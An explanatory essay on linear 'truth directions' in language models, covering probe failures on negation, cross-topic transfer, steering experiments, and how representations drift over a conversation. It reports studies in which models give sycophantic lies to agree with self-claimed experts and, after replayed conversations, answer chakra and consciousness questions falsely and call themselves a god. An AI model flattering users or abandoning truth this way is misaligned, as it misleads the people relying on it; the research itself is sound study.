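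A probe that worked on negated statements about cities can't have been measuring whether text was likely instead of whether it was true, because truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 across those statements. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, which would make the sentence false.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest one reason a model trained only to predict text would learn to separate truth from falsehood. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so telling them apart helps to predict what comes next. They trained a one-layer transformer on data with this property. It first memorised individual facts, and much later learned to separate true from false along a direction.

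### What "not" does to a probe

In 2023, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested earlier truth probes and found that they failed on statements containing "not". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports that this happened even when the training data included negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned something that correlates with truth in some sentences but not in general.

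Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. One, t_G, points from false to true in every statement. The other, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. They approximate the pattern for a statement as

μ + τt_G + τpt_P

where μ is the average pattern for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

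Suppose a layer has two units, μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1).

| Statement | τ | p | Pattern | Reading along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | (−1, −1) | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | 0 |

Training a probe on the first two statements would probably yield the direction (1, 1), which separates them perfectly but doesn't separate the other two at all. The first unit alone classifies all four correctly.

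The second unit is 1 whenever the sentence mentions Paris and France together, whatever it says about them. It could be recording that the two belong together, and Marks and Tegmark had proposed "close association" as a feature that probes might detect instead of truth. An affirmative statement is true if the city and the country belong together, and a negated one is true if they don't. So truth depends on both association and negation, just as the colour of an Othello disc depends on whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and the model needs a nonlinear step to compute truth from them. Layers before that step may have no general truth direction.

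In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found such layers in Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks the two the wrong way round scores 0. From the fourth layer onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities scored almost 1 on similar statements. On negated statements, the same probes scored about 0 from the fourth layer to the tenth and did well only in the middle layers.

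The formula accounts for this if t_P starts out longer than t_G. A probe trained on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, while the pattern for a true negated statement is t_G − t_P. If the two directions are at right angles, the probe's reading is the squared length of t_G minus the squared length of t_P. Lengthening t_P to (0, 2) in the example gives 1 − 4 = −3 for "Paris is not in Japan" and 3 for "Paris is not in France", so the probe labels the true statement false and the false statement true. In the seventh layer, Poulis and colleagues found that t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. In the twelfth layer, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers t_G accounted for more than t_P.

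Bürger and colleagues called their two dimensions universal because they appeared in several families of models. Poulis and colleagues regard them as an intermediate stage in the model's computation of whether a statement is true. Poulis and colleagues' description seems better, and it also fits Marks and Tegmark's observation that the directions for city statements and for their negations start out opposed, then lie at right angles, and finally align in later layers.

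### Sums, lists and flattery

A direction that works on statements containing "not" might still fail on other kinds of statement. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", and in a late layer it scored 0.96 on average on statements about cities, even though the two kinds of statement have almost nothing in common except that some are correct.

Statements that required counting were much harder to classify. A probe trained on statements about lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the layer contained some information about whether those statements were correct, but the first probe's direction missed most of it.

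Asking the model "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the directions. For simple statements about cities, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one in many layers. But the angle between two probes can be misleading. If one unit varies between statements and another stays constant, probes along (1, 5) and (1, −5) rank every statement identically, although they point in nearly opposite directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by giving more weight to dimensions in which the patterns vary. The corrected similarity between two probes accounted for 98% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. Poulis and colleagues also tested the old probes on activity recorded with the added question. The probes' scores fell sharply in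 some layers, so the question had changed more than the angle.

Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, including statements true by definition, statements about fictional worlds and statements about ethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but did little better than guessing on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. Probes scored 0.74 on such lies before the model's training as a chat assistant and 0.62 after it, so that training seems to have widened the gap.

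A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues infer that general truth directions exist alongside narrower ones. General directions do exist in the sense that they carry information about truth, but the model need not use them. Suppose a layer encodes the truth of city statements in its first unit and the truth of sums in its second. A probe along (1, 1) classifies both correctly, even if no later layer adds the two units.

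Steering gave some evidence on this point. Ying and colleagues gave a smaller Llama model 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the probability of the right answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along the narrower directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, since a rise of 0.05 multiplies the ratio by only about 1.05. The two-unit example cannot fully explain the fall, because a push along (1, 1) should still help a little with cities. Ying and colleagues think the general direction includes variation related to sycophancy, and steering along the sycophancy direction did lower the ratio even more.

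### When context should matter

Some changes with context are consistent with a truth direction. The truth of "The children are wet" depends on the picture it describes, so a model should rate the statement higher after reading that the children are playing in water. Schouten and colleagues tested this by pairing hypotheses with premises that supported or contradicted them. In one set of science questions, a probe trained without premises gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 alone, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one.

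But on average, an unrelated premise moved this probe's reading about nine-tenths as much as the real premise did, and random characters moved it at least as much. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved the effect of irrelevant context. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) likewise reports that relevant context usually, but not always, changes the difference between a model's representations of true and false statements more than random context does.

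Schouten and colleagues also intervened on the premise by moving its pattern towards "false". This lowered the reading for a supported hypothesis by at most about ten percentage points. The model therefore used the premise's position along the direction, or something else the intervention changed, when it processed the next sentence. But they measured the result along the same direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's answers would have changed.

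### Drift over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of context that builds up over several exchanges. They gave Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters, balanced sets of yes-or-no questions, each answered once with "Yes" and once with "No". They trained a probe to distinguish factual answers from false ones using the model's activity at the answer.

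Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After two examples, the probe classified false answers to new questions as factual and factual answers as false. The probe might have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give. They therefore trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day examples, so that it had to pick out the factual answer whatever the instructions.

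They then replayed two conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. They subtracted the false answer's score from the factual answer's for each question, then added up the differences. A question whose factual answer scores 2 and false answer scores −1 contributes 3, or −3 if the scores are swapped.

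The total for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same through both conversations. The total for questions about the subject of the conversation became negative. The model's own answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakra conversation |
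|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The correct answers to the chakra questions are less open to dispute than the answer to whether a language model has experiences. The reversal also occurred when Gemma itself had written the replies. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little.

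A further test used a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The probe's readings swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. In another test, the readings changed much less after science-fiction stories the user had requested, even when the story was about a language model that becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents statements according to the role it is playing, and not that its underlying knowledge has changed.

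Geiger and colleagues point out that an internal state gets its content both from what causes it and from what it causes. Context could therefore change which statements receive a high reading or what a high reading does. The replayed conversations show the first kind of change, because most statements kept their positions while the ones about chakras moved. If the direction had simply reversed its meaning, the general facts should have reversed too, as they did on opposite day with the first probe.

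A change of the second kind would weaken a causal claim more, because the same reading would then lead to different answers. Lampinen and colleagues tested for this by steering the model along a direction that predicts, just before the model answers, whether the factual answer is "yes". With no conversation, pushing along this direction made the model more likely to say "yes". The same push still did so after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it made "no" more likely, so the effect of a fixed push can reverse with context. In their main experiments, Lampinen and colleagues used a different direction, measured after the answer, and they say they can't easily test whether it plays a causal role.

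### Conditions for representing truth

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding sets three conditions for saying that part of a language model represents a property, much like Millière and Buckner's. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and misrepresentation must be possible. Probes show that truth directions carry information. The evidence for use is strongest for simple statements, where Marks and Tegmark's interventions changed the model's verdicts. Bürger and colleagues didn't intervene, and list this as future work. Whether the model has misrepresented something depends on what we take the direction to represent. If the direction in Gemma stands for truth, the model misrepresented claims about chakras after the conversation, but if it stands for what the current speaker accepts, the model represented them correctly, because the speaker in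 that conversation does accept them.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling something in a model a representation of belief. It should be accurate on subjects on which the model can be expected to have accurate information. It should be coherent, so that it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true. It should also be uniform, working the same way across subjects, and the model should use it.

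Context-dependence is mainly a problem for uniformity. Suppose a model had one truth direction for cities, another for sums and a third for replies to users who claim expertise. Each could be accurate on its own subject; Ying and colleagues' probes scored above 0.95 on the kinds of statement they were trained on. Each could also give a statement and its negation opposite labels, and affect the model's answers. The model would then meet the other three conditions in every context but have no single representation of truth.

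Negation is a partial exception because it also affects coherence. In the example with the longer t_P, the probe trained on affirmative statements gives 5 for "Paris is in France" and 3 for "Paris is not in France", so it marks both as true. A direction that marked what the current speaker accepts would be accurate in the chakra conversation, where accuracy seems at first to fail, and would also work uniformly for both sides of the scripted argument. Similarly, relabelling "black" and "white" as "mine" and "yours" revealed a simple direction in the Othello network. Schouten and colleagues mention that critics of truth probes, including Levinstein and Herrmann, had already warned that a probe might detect what someone in the text would believe.

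A truth direction can be a cause without working the same way in every context, because a causal claim doesn't have to cover any minimum range of cases. But saying that the model answered "TRUE" "because it represented the statement as true" suggests that the same thing would happen with other statements. The property should therefore be projectable, as Ramsey and colleagues required of beliefs.

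### No general truth feature

If the truth direction changes with context, the model may have no general truth feature, only narrower ones for particular subjects. In that case, later layers should use each of these features separately. If an experimenter copied the geography feature's value from "Paris is in France" into the model's processing of a false sum, the model should still classify the sum as false.

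Ying and colleagues' steering results slightly favour this response, and the failure to transfer to lists of five cities also fits it. The probe trained on sums and tested on cities counts against an extreme version of it, because a direction useful only for arithmetic should have scored about 0.5 on cities. However, this is only a probe result, and nobody has shown that a shared direction controls both kinds of verdict.

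Narrow features can still support program explanations. "It represented the city statement as true" could explain a verdict on Paris just as "G4 is yours" explained the prediction of H3. On this view, though, the general claim that a model says "TRUE" because it represents a statement as true would only be a list of cases: the model represented a city statement as true, or a sum as correct, or a definition as accurate, and so on. It would be like the list of targets, food, tickles and shocks that might make the pigeon peck.

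### Truth as a relation to context

Another response is that there is a general truth feature, but it consists in how a pattern relates to its context. For example, in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a pattern representing "Paris and France belong together" corresponds to a true statement if the sentence is affirmative and a false one if it contains "not". Later layers would have to combine the pattern with the context. Inserting the same pattern into two contexts should therefore have different effects, and changing only the activity that carries the context should reverse the statement's classification as true or false.

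A relational property can program for an effect. A square peg sticks because the hole is round and no wider than the peg, and this explanation is just as good even though the same peg would drop through a larger hole. Similarly, the fact that the city is in the country and the sentence is affirmative can ensure that the model is in one of many states that lead to "TRUE".

The explanation works only if someone can state the relation without referring to the model's answer. Smolensky's patterns for coffee changed with context, and no rule connected them. If a model's "true" patterns share only the fact that each leads to "TRUE" in its own context, then the supposed relation is just a list of patterns, and it explains the answer no better than fragility explains why a glass broke.

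For conversations, "accepted by the current speaker" is a rule of the right kind, and an experimenter could test it. In the scripted argument, replacing whatever activity identifies the speaker should reverse the model's answer about whether it is conscious, but not its answer about whether sound travels through a vacuum, since both speakers would agree on that. Until someone tries this, the rule is a plausible summary of the readings, but there is no evidence that later layers follow it.

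### A claim with a stated range

The most cautious response is to limit the claim. One might claim only that, from the middle layers of a certain model onwards, a direction marks the truth of simple statements about cities, affirmative or negated, when nobody has asked the model to play a role. Under those conditions, later layers should respond in the same way to all high readings, whichever city the statement is about. The limited claim does not cover statements about other subjects, such as arithmetic or chakras.

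Most causal explanations have limits of this kind. For example, boiling water cracks a sealed glass container but not an open one. The claim about truth can be a full program explanation within its range, although a narrow range makes it less stable in Woodward's sense. It becomes a list of cases only if the range is defined as "the prompts on which the direction works", because then nobody could tell beforehand whether a new prompt falls within it.

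The range of contexts is hard to describe independently. "Short conversations" is inaccurate, because Gemma's readings for general facts held up in both long ones. "No false claims earlier in the text" is also inaccurate, because the readings hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. The description has to include how the statement relates to what the current speaker has been saying. Adding that to the cautious response means starting to specify the rule that the relational response needs.

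For now, the limited claim has the best support, because Marks and Tegmark's interventions used simple statements of this kind. Someone explaining a verdict from the middle of a long conversation can't rely on those results and would have to move the activity along the direction in that conversation to see whether the verdict changes.
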